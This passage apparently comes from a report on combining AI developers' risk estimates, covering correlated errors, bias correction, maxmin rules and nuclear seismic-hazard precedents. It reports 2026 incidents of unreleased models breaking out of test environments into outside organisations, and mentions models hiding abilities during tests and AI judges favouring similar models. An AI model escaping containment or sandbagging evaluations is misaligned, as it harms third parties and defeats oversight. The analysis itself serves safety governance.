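Now suppose the true risk is 10%, which is −2.2 in log-odds. The lowest of five independent errors is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the middle, and the highest is equally far above it. Correlated errors lie closer together, so both distances shrink by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.6 they are 0.74 standard deviations. Converting the expected log-odds back to probabilities gives these typical estimates:

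| Errors | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no shared bias | 3.4% | 10% | 26% |
| ρ = 0.6, no shared bias | 5.1% | 10% | 19% |
| ρ = 0.6, b = −1 | 1.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% |

In the last row, even the most pessimistic developer's estimate is below the true risk of 10%. The highest of the five estimates would reach 10% in only about 38% of cases.

In the first two rows, correlation also weakens the selection effect. The most optimistic developer does less damage by acting alone when the others are nearly as optimistic, so pooling has less to correct. The next table repeats the earlier comparison of decision rules for a step that is harmful by one standard deviation, but with a correlation of 0.6. In the last column, all the developers are also too optimistic by one standard deviation on average.

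| Rule | Harmful step taken (ρ = 0.6) | With shared optimism as well |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 38% | 80% |
| One fixed developer decides | 16% | 50% |
| Median, or majority vote | 12% | 50% |
| Mean | 11% | 50% |
| Most pessimistic developer decides | 2% | 20% |

When developers' errors are independent, taking the mean of their estimates cuts the rate of wrong decisions from 58% to 1.3%. When their errors are correlated, it cuts the rate from 38% to 11%. Most of that improvement comes from no longer letting the most optimistic developer decide, since letting one fixed developer decide does almost as well. If the developers also share a bias, the mean does no better than chance, although it still leads to fewer wrong decisions than letting any developer act on its own estimate.

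### How much developers' errors overlap

Nobody appears to have measured ρ for AI developers' risk estimates. The closest human evidence comes from panels of experts who answered seed questions. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 40 such panels with 698 experts. For each question, he noted where the true value fell in each expert's range of possible values, and found that these positions had a mean correlation of 0.39 between experts. At that correlation, five experts would be worth about two independent ones.

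Broomell and Budescu list much higher correlations from earlier studies, including 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But these are correlations between the experts' judgements. Two doctors who are both right will also agree, so these figures overstate how much experts' errors overlap.

Developers often rely on the same outside organisations to test and evaluate their models. METR's May 2026 report covered four companies, and a gap in its methods could have affected the conclusions about all of them. Incidents that summer showed how such gaps can arise. An unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few weeks later, Anthropic revealed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). A Meta model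 also reached an outside system during a test.

Ofonagoro's (2026) headline, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, links all three companies' incidents to one vendor. *Тести безпеки штучного інтелекту самовільно хакнули кілька авторитетних інтернет-ресурсів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, links only Anthropic's and Meta's incidents to the vendor, a start-up called Irregular. In both the Anthropic and Meta cases, a misconfiguration had given the models a route to the internet. A model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI got out through a leak in a different organisation's test environment.

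One vendor's mistakes can therefore affect several developers at once. But the OpenAI and Moonshot cases suggest that the more important shared error was trusting test environments to contain the models. Companies often test unreleased models with the usual safeguards switched off, which makes the environment the main protection. The incidents don't show how often that protection fails, because tests that go as planned aren't reported. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that AI labs and security firms were reconsidering how they test advanced models in response.

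Staff who move between AI developers take their methods and assumptions with them, which probably makes the developers' errors more similar. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligent AI, joined Anthropic in 2024. The effect is probably weaker when someone leaves because of a disagreement about safety.

Developers increasingly use language models to grade tests and supervise other models. If those models make the same mistakes, the mistakes can appear in every assessment that relies on them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.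 More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Models used as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. A developer that asks a rival's model to evaluate its own model may therefore get a more favourable review than it deserves if the two models are similar.

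Recent models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge which of two answers was better. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. Smaller models can share errors just as strongly. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different small models made rough numerical estimates whose errors had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 such estimates were worth 1.65 independent ones.

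In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three older models forecast 568 events and found an even higher error correlation, 0.77. But he measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 or 0. If two forecasters both correctly say 50% for every toss of a fair coin, their errors on this measure are always identical, though neither has made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects events that nobody could have predicted.

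None of these studies measured companies' risk estimates. Developers also have private test results on different models, which should make their errors less alike. But given how much they share, a correlation of 0.6 between their errors seems a reasonable guess. To justify assuming independent errors, a group would need much better evidence than agreement between its members. Cooke found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. The experts who agreed most with the others about what their ranges would contain tended to be more accurate when the panel was accurate overall, but less accurate when it was not.

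### Is the shared bias towards optimism?

Estimates made before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 show how optimism can depend on people's roles. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the accident commission, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the very low ones. At one meeting, he asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance of an engine failure ending a flight. The engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. The manager at first declined to give a number, then said 1 in 100,000.

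NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two would have been 39% if the risk per flight had been 1 in 100, but about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000, as NASA's managers estimated. If five space agencies had each submitted an estimate like that from their managers, they could have agreed closely and all been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. AI developers' pooled estimates could be wrong in the same way if executives supply all of them.

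Some evidence suggests that AI developers are too optimistic about risk. They profit from releasing models, several of them trusted test environments that failed, and forecasters have underestimated AI progress. But faster progress could also improve defences against misuse, so underestimating a model's abilities doesn't always mean underestimating its danger.

Other evidence suggests that developers' estimates are too pessimistic. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. People who worry about AI are also more likely to choose jobs assessing its risks, and superforecasters have given much lower estimates of extinction risk than AI experts. A company may also gain from exaggerating the danger, since a dangerous model sounds powerful. The AI models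 in Spiro's study overestimated the probability of events by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so developers that rely on such models might overestimate the risk of catastrophe too.

Optimism still seems the more likely bias when a company assesses its own release, because the company gains from a low estimate and outsiders bear most of the harm from a mistake. There is much less evidence about how large the bias is. Each developer could help by submitting separate estimates from its executives and its engineers, since a gap between them like the one at NASA would be a warning.

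### Adding assessors with different evidence

A new assessor helps most when its errors are unlike the existing group's. At ρ = 0.6, adding a sixth developer would raise the group's worth only from 1.47 to 1.50 independent estimates. Adding an equally accurate outsider with independent errors would raise it to 2.47 if the coordinator gave the outsider about 40% of the weight, or to 2.0 if all six were weighted equally.

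Using different experts isn't enough to make their judgements independent if they all see the same evidence. In the model that Broomell and Budescu use, experts combine several pieces of information, or cues, and their agreement usually depends more on the correlation between the cues than on differences in how the experts weigh them. Broomell and Budescu tested this by asking 16 baseball enthusiasts to value players from statistics. When the statistics had an average correlation of 0.74, the participants' judgements had a correlation of 0.88. The correlation between judgements fell to 0.61 when the statistics had an average correlation of 0.27.

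An outside assessor should therefore run its own tests and avoid the vendors and AI models that the developers use. It might also use a different kind of evidence, such as the accident records of other industries. But independence doesn't make up for a lack of competence. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker AI judges to six frontier ones, the group became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. The three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did better on their own, at 93.3%.

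Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, warn that the same correlation can come from shared evidence, shared training or direct communication, and that each cause needs different treatment. If two developers used the same test results, the coordinator should count the results once. If they were trained in the same methods, their separate results are still useful, but the group needs someone with other methods to check them. If nobody knows whether a test is reliable, repeating it can be more informative than running a different one, because consistent results suggest that the test isn't just producing noise.

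### Asking developers to predict each other's answers

In another remedy, each developer gives its own estimate and predicts the average of the others' estimates. Palley and Soll proposed this method, called pivoting, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. It is meant to restore the weight that private evidence loses in an ordinary average. Developers don't know each other's private evidence, so they tend to predict that the others' estimates will be close to what the shared evidence implies. If the actual average is higher than they predicted, their private evidence probably points to a higher risk, and the average should be adjusted further upward.

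Write f for the average estimate and g for the average prediction. The original "minimal pivot" is f + (f − g). Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, doubles the correction:

f + 2 × (f − g)

In the running example, f is 6.8%. If the developers had predicted an average of 5%, the minimal pivot would be 8.6% and the neutral pivot 10.4%. Rilling tested the formulas on data from twelve experiments with tasks such as estimating calories and predicting basketball results. The neutral pivot was more accurate than the ordinary average in all twelve experiments, and in eight it was the most accurate of the seven methods he compared.

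Those experiments had between 46 and 165 participants. Rilling's guarantee that the neutral pivot does at least as well as the ordinary average holds only for large crowds. *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) notes that most theoretical results on such methods assume either many forecasters or a particular pattern of shared information. With five developers, one careless prediction could change the result substantially. The formula can also give negative values for small risks. If the developers had predicted an average of 11%, the neutral pivot would be −1.6%.

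Pivoting also can't detect a false assumption that everyone makes. If all five developers wrongly trust the same safeguard and expect the others to trust it too, their predictions of each other's estimates will match the estimates themselves, and the formula will change nothing. A gap between f and g is best treated as a reason to ask for the private evidence behind it.

### Measuring the correlation with seed questions

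Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used seed questions to test whether experts' errors were independent. They marked each expert's best guess on each question as too high or too low, then used simulations to check whether the experts erred in the same direction more often than independent experts would.

Statistical tests rejected independence of errors in 12 of the 14 panels with at least 14 seed questions, and in none of the 12 panels with fewer. Those 12 may also have had correlated errors, but too few questions to show them. Developers would need many more than ten questions for a useful estimate of ρ, the correlation between their errors. If two developers' errors had a measured correlation of 0.6 over ten questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.9. With 50 questions, it would run from about 0.4 to 0.75.

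One of the panels, from a nuclear safety study of dispersion, shows both kinds of shared error. On 8 of the 23 questions, all eight experts guessed too low. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one question. Each expert also guessed too low more often than too high, which suggests a shared bias.

The coordinator should calculate the correlation for each pair of developers as well as the average. Hossain and colleagues found that when a smaller group of judges shares a weakness, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. If three of five developers use the same flawed test, their estimates could determine the median.

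Errors may also be more correlated for dangerous releases than for safe ones. Li and Hai (2026) allowed for this kind of difference when they modelled votes by 28 language models in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They found that shared errors set a minimum error rate for majority votes, however many members vote. Shared errors can also change how many approvals a group should require. A model that hides its abilities during tests might fool all five AI developers at once, even if their errors on ordinary questions are nearly independent.

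Knowing ρ does not guarantee a better pooled estimate. Kallen and Cooke tried a formula that adjusts for correlation between experts, and it was less well calibrated than an equally weighted pool in both panels they examined. In the dispersion study, the formula's calibration score was 0.0001, compared with 0.15 for equal weights. It is safer to use a measured correlation to judge how uncertain the group should be than to use it to calculate complicated weights.

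### Correcting for bias explicitly

If the group thinks its members share a bias b, it can subtract b from the pooled log-odds. With b = −1, this multiplies the pooled odds by about 2.7 and raises the arithmetic pool from 6.8% to 17%. The group would reach the same decisions without adjusting the pool if it lowered its limit from 5% to 1.9%.

Seed questions can suggest a value for b. Suppose the developers predict that their monitors will miss 5% of planted attacks, and the monitors miss 12%. The developers' log-odds were too low by 0.95. Their bias about catastrophe could be larger or smaller, but 0.95 is a measured starting point. The group should keep asking such questions, because developers that know about the correction could lower their estimates to cancel it.

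Uncertainty about the bias can also raise the corrected risk. If b is equally likely to be 0 or −2, the corrected risk is the mean of 6.8% and 35%, or 21%, compared with 17% if b is known to be −1. If the developers are equally likely to be too optimistic (b = −1) or too pessimistic (b = +1), the corrected risk is the mean of 17% and 2.6%, or 9.6%. This is still above the uncorrected 6.8%, so a group has a reason to raise its estimate even if it doesn't know the direction of its bias.

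## Deferring to the most pessimistic developer

Every method so far turns the five estimates into a single number by averaging, weighting or adjusting them. A group that distrusts any combined number can keep all five and ask whether the release would be acceptable even if the most pessimistic developer were right. In the running example, the group would treat the risk as 20%. This is good protection against optimism, but it also blocks many releases that would have gone well.

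### Keeping the estimates as a set

An imprecise probability is a set or range of probabilities used in place of a single number. The five developers' estimates form a set that runs from 0.1% to 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. The group is committed only to what all its members accept, for example that the risk is no higher than 20%.

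A set of estimates preserves information that an average loses. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, imagines a doctor who thinks two patients each have a two-thirds chance of disease. One patient's tests all agree, while the other's contradict each other. Hill thinks the doctor could reasonably be more cautious about an invasive treatment for the second patient, though the probabilities are the same. Likewise, five developers who all said 2.4% would have the same geometric pool as developers A to E, but their highest estimate would be 2.4% instead of 20%.

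Keeping a set of estimates also combines the advantages of the two main averages. The geometric pool gives the same result whether developers update on shared evidence before or after combining their estimates, and the arithmetic pool bases the probability of each event only on their estimates for that event. Stewart and Ojea Quintana (2018), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, prove that the full range between the lowest and highest estimates has both properties. If a published test multiplies everyone's odds of catastrophe by 4, the range becomes 0.4% to 50% whether the developers update or combine first.

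However, private evidence may not change the range. If a secret test raises D's estimate from 2.7% to 10%, the range stays the same because E's estimate is already 20%. Stewart and Ojea Quintana consider this correct, since evidence that only one member has seen isn't yet common ground. This gives developers another reason to tell each other how strong their private evidence is before they submit final estimates.

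### The maxmin rule

A range of probabilities doesn't settle what to do. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, analysed the best-known rule for choosing with one. For each option, the group calculates the expected value under every probability in the set and keeps the lowest result. It then chooses the option whose lowest result is best. In symbols, the value of an option f is

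J(f) = min EUₚ(f), over all p in C

where C is the set of probabilities and EUₚ(f) is the expected value of f if p is correct.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions acts as if following this rule with some set C. One condition is aversion to uncertainty. Suppose a ball is drawn from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions, and someone is indifferent between a bet on black and a bet on white. The condition requires them to like half of each bet at least as much as either whole bet, since the two halves together pay the same whichever colour is drawn. The theorem doesn't show that C should consist of a panel's estimates. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2011), in *Aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, call that choice "a little extreme".

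Suppose a successful release is worth 1, a catastrophe costs 20 and not releasing is worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe is p, then

expected value of releasing = (1 − p) × 1 − p × 20 = 1 − 21p

This is positive only if p is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. The value falls steadily as p rises, so the worst case always comes from the highest estimate, whether the set contains only the five estimates or every number between them. At E's 20%, the value is −3.2, so the group should hold back.

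The table compares this result with the averages. Its last column shows how large the loss from a catastrophe must be, if a success is worth 1, before the group holds back.

| Estimate used | Risk | Value of releasing | Hold back if a catastrophe costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.1% | 0.98 | 999 |
| Geometric pool | 2.4% | 0.50 | 41 |
| Median | 3% | 0.37 | 32 |
| Arithmetic pool | 6.8% | −0.43 | 14 |
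| Highest | 20% | −3.2 | 4 |

If a catastrophe costs 20, the group would release the model if it used the median or the geometric pool, and hold back if it used the arithmetic pool or the highest estimate. All four methods lead to the same decision if the cost is less than 4 or more than 41. If the cost is 1,000, even A should hold back based on its own estimate. For the very worst outcomes, how bad the group considers a catastrophe may therefore matter more than how it combines the estimates.

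A compromise, which economists call the Hurwicz or α-maxmin rule, considers the best case as well as the worst. For a go-or-stop choice, it means using

risk = α × highest estimate + (1 − α) × lowest estimate

The group defers entirely to E when α = 1 and to A when α = 0. The combined estimate reaches 4.8% when α is about 0.23, so the group should hold back if α is any higher. The arithmetic pool gives the same risk as setting α to 0.34, and the median gives the same risk as setting it to 0.15. No evidence about AI can show which α is right, because α reflects how cautious the group wants to be. The compromise also ignores B, C and D, so its result would be the same if all three moved to 0.1% or to 20%.

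### Why irreversible steps might justify it

Nobody can recall published weights, so waiting can be worthwhile even when the average risk estimate is low enough to justify publishing, as long as the developers can learn more about the risks in the meantime.

Suppose the loss from a catastrophe were only 10. Releasing now would have an expected value of 0.25 under the arithmetic pool. Suppose also that a year of testing would reveal which developer is right, but that the delay would reduce the value of success from 1 to 0.9. The group would then release the model only if A, B or C turned out to be right, and waiting would have an expected value of 0.45. If the group learned nothing during the year, releasing after the delay would have an expected value of only 0.16. Waiting is therefore a good choice if someone can test E's reasons for concern in that time, but not if the disagreement would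 remain unchanged.

Not knowing which developer is right is another reason for caution. The arithmetic pool gives each developer a one-in-five chance of being right, though no track record supports that figure. The group should hold back even if it thinks E is probably wrong, as long as it gives E more than about a 7.5% chance of being right and divides the rest equally among the other four.

These arguments support caution under any rule. A group that averages its risk estimates could account for them by also estimating what it would learn from waiting. If its members can't agree on that, using the highest risk estimate is a simpler substitute.

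### Larger panels and careless estimates

Adding a developer to the panel can only raise the highest estimate or leave it unchanged. Suppose the true risk is 3% and each developer's log-odds have an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will typically be about 5% with two developers, 9% with five and 17% with twenty. With a limit of 4.8%, the group would usually block a release that should go ahead, and would do so more often as it added developers.

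Stewart and Ojea Quintana discuss a similar objection from Robert Nau, who thought that a pooled opinion should be able to become more precise as more people join. They reply that the set is meant to find what everyone accepts, and that a group should reduce its uncertainty by gathering evidence. E's odds of catastrophe are 1 to 4 and the limit is 1 to 20, so shared test results would bring E below the limit if they were more than five times as likely for a safe release as for a catastrophic one. This is a good reply when such tests are possible, but random errors would still push the highest estimate up. The group should at least fix its membership before anyone submits an estimate.

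One careless estimate can also decide the outcome. Crès and colleagues point out that the range is 10% to 40% whether nine experts say 40% and one says 10%, or the reverse. A company that has fallen behind could exploit this by claiming a 50% risk whenever a rival is ready to release. Outliers can dominate averages too, as one seismic expert's estimates did in a study of American nuclear plants, but the effect is greatest when the group uses only the highest estimate.

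On the other hand, the rule makes it harder to push a dangerous release through. E alone could bring the arithmetic pool below the limit by lowering its estimate, but the highest estimate would fall below the limit only if both D and E lowered theirs. The group could keep this protection and limit abuse by treating a high estimate as grounds for a pause instead of a permanent veto. For example, E might have two months to show its reasons to an outside evaluator, after which the group would decide by the arithmetic pool.

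### The cost of blocking good steps

In the earlier comparison of decision rules, deferring to the most pessimistic developer blocked 58% of good steps when errors were independent. If harmful and good steps are equally common in that model, this rule beats taking the mean only when taking a harmful step is at least 45 times as bad as missing a good one. With an error correlation of 0.6, that threshold falls to about 3 times, because averaging protects the group much less and the most pessimistic estimate is less extreme.

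A group could also keep the mean and adopt a stricter limit. If the developers' errors are independent, a limit that lets through as few harmful steps as the pessimistic rule does would block only 23% of good steps. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it would block 33%, compared with 38% under the pessimistic rule. The stricter limit is better in both cases, but to set it correctly the group has to know how large the errors are and how strongly they are correlated. Using the highest estimate doesn't require knowing either, and it automatically makes the group more cautious when the developers disagree more.

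### When waiting is dangerous too

The example so far assumes that nothing bad happens if the group holds back. But a less careful company might release a similar model, or defenders might lack a tool they need against an attack. The set should therefore contain each developer's estimates for both going ahead and holding back.

Suppose B puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% if the group publishes the model's weights and 20% if it doesn't, because B expects a reckless rival to fill the gap. E puts the risk at 20% with publication and 5% without it. The worst case for publishing is −3.2, from E's estimate. The worst case for holding back is 20% × −20, or −4, from B's. If no other developer's estimates are higher, the maxmin rule favours publishing, so it doesn't always favour the reversible option.

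*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper on decision theory, pairs maxmin with a more demanding test, under which one option beats another only if it is at least as good under every probability in the set. B's estimates favour releasing and E's favour holding back, so neither option passes. The group then needs a default, and for an irreversible step the sensible default is to wait. This leads to the same decision as maxmin unless holding back also carries risk. In that case waiting by default is safer, but the danger B fears could get worse while the group waits.

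### Agreement that hides danger

The highest estimate offers little protection when all the developers make the same mistake, because even that estimate can be below the true risk, as the earlier calculations showed. If all five say 1%, the release goes ahead even if the true risk is much higher. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) analyses groups whose set of probabilities contains only weighted averages of their members' views, so the group adds no uncertainty beyond its members' disagreement. This restriction is reasonable if the members' errors are independent, but it does not account for an error they all share.

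Asking each developer for a range would help a little. If all five said "about 1%, but possibly 6%", the group would use 6% and hold back. But if they didn't suspect that their shared assumption was false, their ranges would still be too narrow.

Developers can also agree for conflicting reasons. In the earlier example, two developers both put the overall risk at 1%, though they disagreed sharply about misalignment and safeguards. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, calls such agreement "spurious unanimity" and proposes a pooling method that doesn't automatically preserve it. Using the highest overall estimate preserves the agreement at 1%, so the release would go ahead. Using the higher estimate for each step gives 50% × 50%, or 25%, and the group would hold back.

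### Milder versions of the rule

The simplest change is to drop the highest estimate, so that one developer can't block a release alone. In the running example, D's 10% then becomes the highest and the group still holds back. If D had said 4%, the release would go ahead over E's objection. In the model with independent errors, this change reduces the share of good steps blocked from 58% to 18%, while the share of harmful steps taken rises only from 0.01% to 0.3%. But E may be the only developer to have found a real danger, so the group should examine E's reasons before dropping the estimate.

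Crès and colleagues propose a method that accounts for how many experts hold each view. The group chooses a range of acceptable weights for its members and uses whichever weights give the worst result. If no developer may have more than 40% of the weight, the highest possible risk estimate is 12.6%, with 40% of the weight on E, 40% on D and 20% on C. This is well below 20% but still too high for a release. Any range that includes equal weights gives at least 6.8%.

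The method makes more difference on a larger panel. Suppose nine assessors say 1%, one says 20%, and nobody may have more than 15% of the weight. The highest weighted average is just under 4%, so the release goes ahead. If nine say 20% and one says 1%, the highest average is 20% and the group holds back. Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, shows that this is the only method that respects unanimous preferences, provided the group's evaluation of an option depends only on the experts' evaluations of it.

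The method also works when developers give ranges. If each developer's range ran from half its estimate to double, the upper ends would be 0.2%, 2%, 6%, 20% and 40%. Equal weights would then give 13.6%, which allows for each developer's own doubts as well as the disagreement among developers. Developers wouldn't have to reveal their ranges, because applying the weights to each developer's worst-case value for the release gives the same answer.

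Crès and colleagues argue against using only the overlap between developers' ranges. If one developer says the risk is at most 3% and another says it is at least 3%, the overlap is exactly 3%, and the group would be certain of a figure that neither developer was certain of.

Hill (2018) objects that the ordinary maxmin rule uses the same range of probabilities for a $1 bet as for a $1 billion bet. He proposes a series of ranges, each inside the next, with wider ranges for more important decisions. The developers might use 3% for minor decisions, 1% to 10% for more serious ones, and 0.1% to 20% for the most serious.

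Suppose the developers are considering a small trial that they can stop at any time, with possible gains and losses a thousandth the size of a full release's. The limit is still 4.8%, because the loss from failure would still be 20 times the gain from success. If the estimates are the same, the ordinary maxmin rule would block the trial, while Hill's version would use 3% and allow it. Hill's version would require the widest range of estimates for publishing the weights, so the group would use 20% and decide against publishing.

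Climate scientists already report uncertainty in a similar way. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) cites a 2021 assessment of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The best estimate was 3°C, with high confidence in a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and medium confidence that the figure was very likely below 5°C.

In Hill's scheme, experts supply the ranges and policymakers decide how much confidence each decision requires. If a developer gives only a single range, nobody can tell whether it set the upper end at 20% because of the evidence or because it is cautious. Separating evidence from caution would let developers report what they believe while a government or another body that represents the people at risk chooses the level of caution.

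The group would still need to merge the developers' ranges. In his 2026 paper, Hill shows that the merged ranges can centre on either the arithmetic or the geometric pool, depending on how each expert's confidence declines as values move away from their best estimate. With the arithmetic pool, the five developers would start from 6.8% and hold back even if the decision required very little confidence. With the geometric pool, they would start from 2.4% and go ahead with minor steps, but hold back from any step important enough to require a range that reaches 4.8%.

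## Lessons from earthquake risk estimates for nuclear plants

In Hill's scheme, experts describe the uncertainty and policymakers decide how cautious to be. Nuclear safety engineers have long divided the work similarly when estimating earthquake risk. In the late 1980s, two studies of the same American nuclear plants reached very different results, and the dispute led to detailed rules for combining experts' judgements. AI developers would face many of the same problems, without some of the advantages earthquake experts have.

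### How engineers estimate earthquake hazard

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates the chance that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength, usually within a year. Analysts divide the region into sources, which are faults or areas where earthquakes start, and estimate how often each source produces earthquakes of each size. A ground-motion model then gives the range of shaking that an earthquake of a certain size and distance would cause at the site. The analysts add up the contributions of all the sources:

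yearly rate = Σ (earthquakes per year from source i) × P(shaking exceeds the level, given an earthquake from source i)

Suppose a nearby area has one earthquake every 100 years, and 1% of these would shake the site harder than 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. A distant fault has one every 500 years, and 5% of those would exceed 0.2g. Each source has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of shaking the site that hard, so the total is 1 in 5,000 per year, or about 0.8% over 40 years.

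Doing this for many strengths of shaking gives a hazard curve. Experts disagree about the sources and the ground-motion models, so analysts repeat the calculation with different versions of both and get a family of curves. They can report the mean curve, which is an arithmetic pool, or the median.

### Two studies of the same plants

The US Geological Survey reconsidered the chance of another earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886, either there or elsewhere on the eastern seaboard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, then sponsored a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study of 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which power companies fund, studied most of the same sites.

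Livermore questioned experts individually, some about earthquake sources and others about ground motion, and calculated the hazard for every pairing of a source expert's answers with a ground-motion expert's. EPRI put its earthquake-source experts into teams, and its own analysts chose and weighted three ground-motion models.

The *Introduction* to the National Research Council's later review reports that both studies ranked the sites in about the same order. But Livermore's mean hazard estimates were consistently higher, at first by orders of magnitude. The medians differed much less.

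The means differed more because they depend heavily on how widely the estimates spread. If estimates of a yearly probability follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of σ in natural logarithms, then

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

With σ = 1, the mean is 1.6 times the median. With σ = 2, it is 7.4 times the median. Two studies could therefore have the same median and still differ by a factor of 4.5 in the mean, only because one reported more uncertainty.

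Livermore's estimates were very spread out. The Department of Energy's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* (1992) notes that Livermore's mean curves generally lay above the 85th percentile of its estimates. On a bell curve of this kind, that means σ is at least 2.1 and the mean is at least 8.6 times the median. The group concluded that nobody should use either study's mean as the single hazard curve for a site. It suspected that Livermore's highest curves were unrealistic, but also noted evidence from past earthquakes that some of EPRI's teams had estimated too few.

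### What caused the gap

Livermore first attributed the gap to technical choices. The two studies had used different ground-motion models and different minimum sizes for the earthquakes they counted, and only Livermore had corrected for local site conditions. These choices didn't explain why competent experts with similar data, some of whom had worked on both studies, had given such different inputs. Livermore later traced the problem to how the experts had been questioned. Once analysts allowed for this, the differences between the means shrank to small factors.

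An invented example shows how the questions can create uncertainty that no expert has. Seismologists often describe how many earthquakes of at least magnitude M a region has each year with the formula

log₁₀(number per year) = a − bM

Suppose records show one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years. An expert says that *a* could be from 2.6 to 3.4 and *b* from 0.9 to 1.1, but knows that a high *a* must go with a high *b* to match the records. These estimates imply one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more every 5,000 to 20,000 years. If the analyst treats the two ranges as unrelated, the most dangerous combination gives one every 800 years and the safest one every 126,000 years. The dangerous combination also implies six times as many magnitude 4 earthquakes as the records show, so the expert would reject it if the analyst pointed this out.

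*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) advises showing experts what their answers imply before finalising them. AI developers who estimate each step towards catastrophe separately need the same check.

### Ground-motion expert 5

One of Livermore's ground-motion experts, called expert 5 in the documents, had a disproportionate effect on the mean. This can happen when one estimate is much higher than the rest. In a hypothetical case, four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, or 21 times the median.

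The best-documented example is Savannah River, a federal nuclear site in South Carolina. After Livermore questioned its experts again, its preliminary estimate of the mean yearly probability of shaking of about 0.20g there fell by a factor of about 8. Part of the drop came from expert 5, who had changed his model by then. According to the Department of Energy's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992), the earthquake-source experts had also mostly narrowed their ranges, and the ground-motion experts had been more explicit about random variation. The Department expected the change in expert 5's model to matter more at sites on rock, where his original answers had affected the results most.

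The Department compared corrections based on the original Livermore results with and without expert 5. The version without him came closer to the revised mean at Savannah River. The Department therefore told its sites that they could approximate a mean by taking the median curves from both studies, with expert 5 left out of Livermore's, and applying a correction factor of 1.80 for low and moderate hazards and 1.65 for high ones.

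The expert later revised his estimate, which makes leaving him out look reasonable in hindsight. But the revised estimate was also only an expert judgement, and no earthquake had shown which version was right.

### The 1997 guidance

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993. Some sponsors wanted it to settle which of the two studies was right, but its seven members, Budnitz and colleagues, wrote guidance for future studies instead. Their main conclusion was that such studies usually differ because of their procedures, not the science.

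The guidance describes four levels of study, so that sponsors can match the effort to the stakes:

| Level | How the study combines expert views |
|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator reviews existing work and judges the range of defensible views |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts researchers who hold different views |
| 3 | The integrator also brings them together to debate, often in workshops |
| 4 | A panel of experts gives its own estimates, and a facilitator-integrator combines them |

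At every level, one person or small team takes responsibility for the result. The committee thought that earlier studies had spread responsibility too widely, and that some experts had felt no connection to the final numbers. It rejected a "weak" integrator who mechanically combines answers without discussing them.

Experts on a Level 4 panel have to act as evaluators, which means judging all the credible models, including their rivals'. Advocates of particular models may present their case, but in a separate role. Each panel member first gives a personal estimate and then estimates what the whole informed scientific community would say if it had seen the same evidence. The final result should represent that community.

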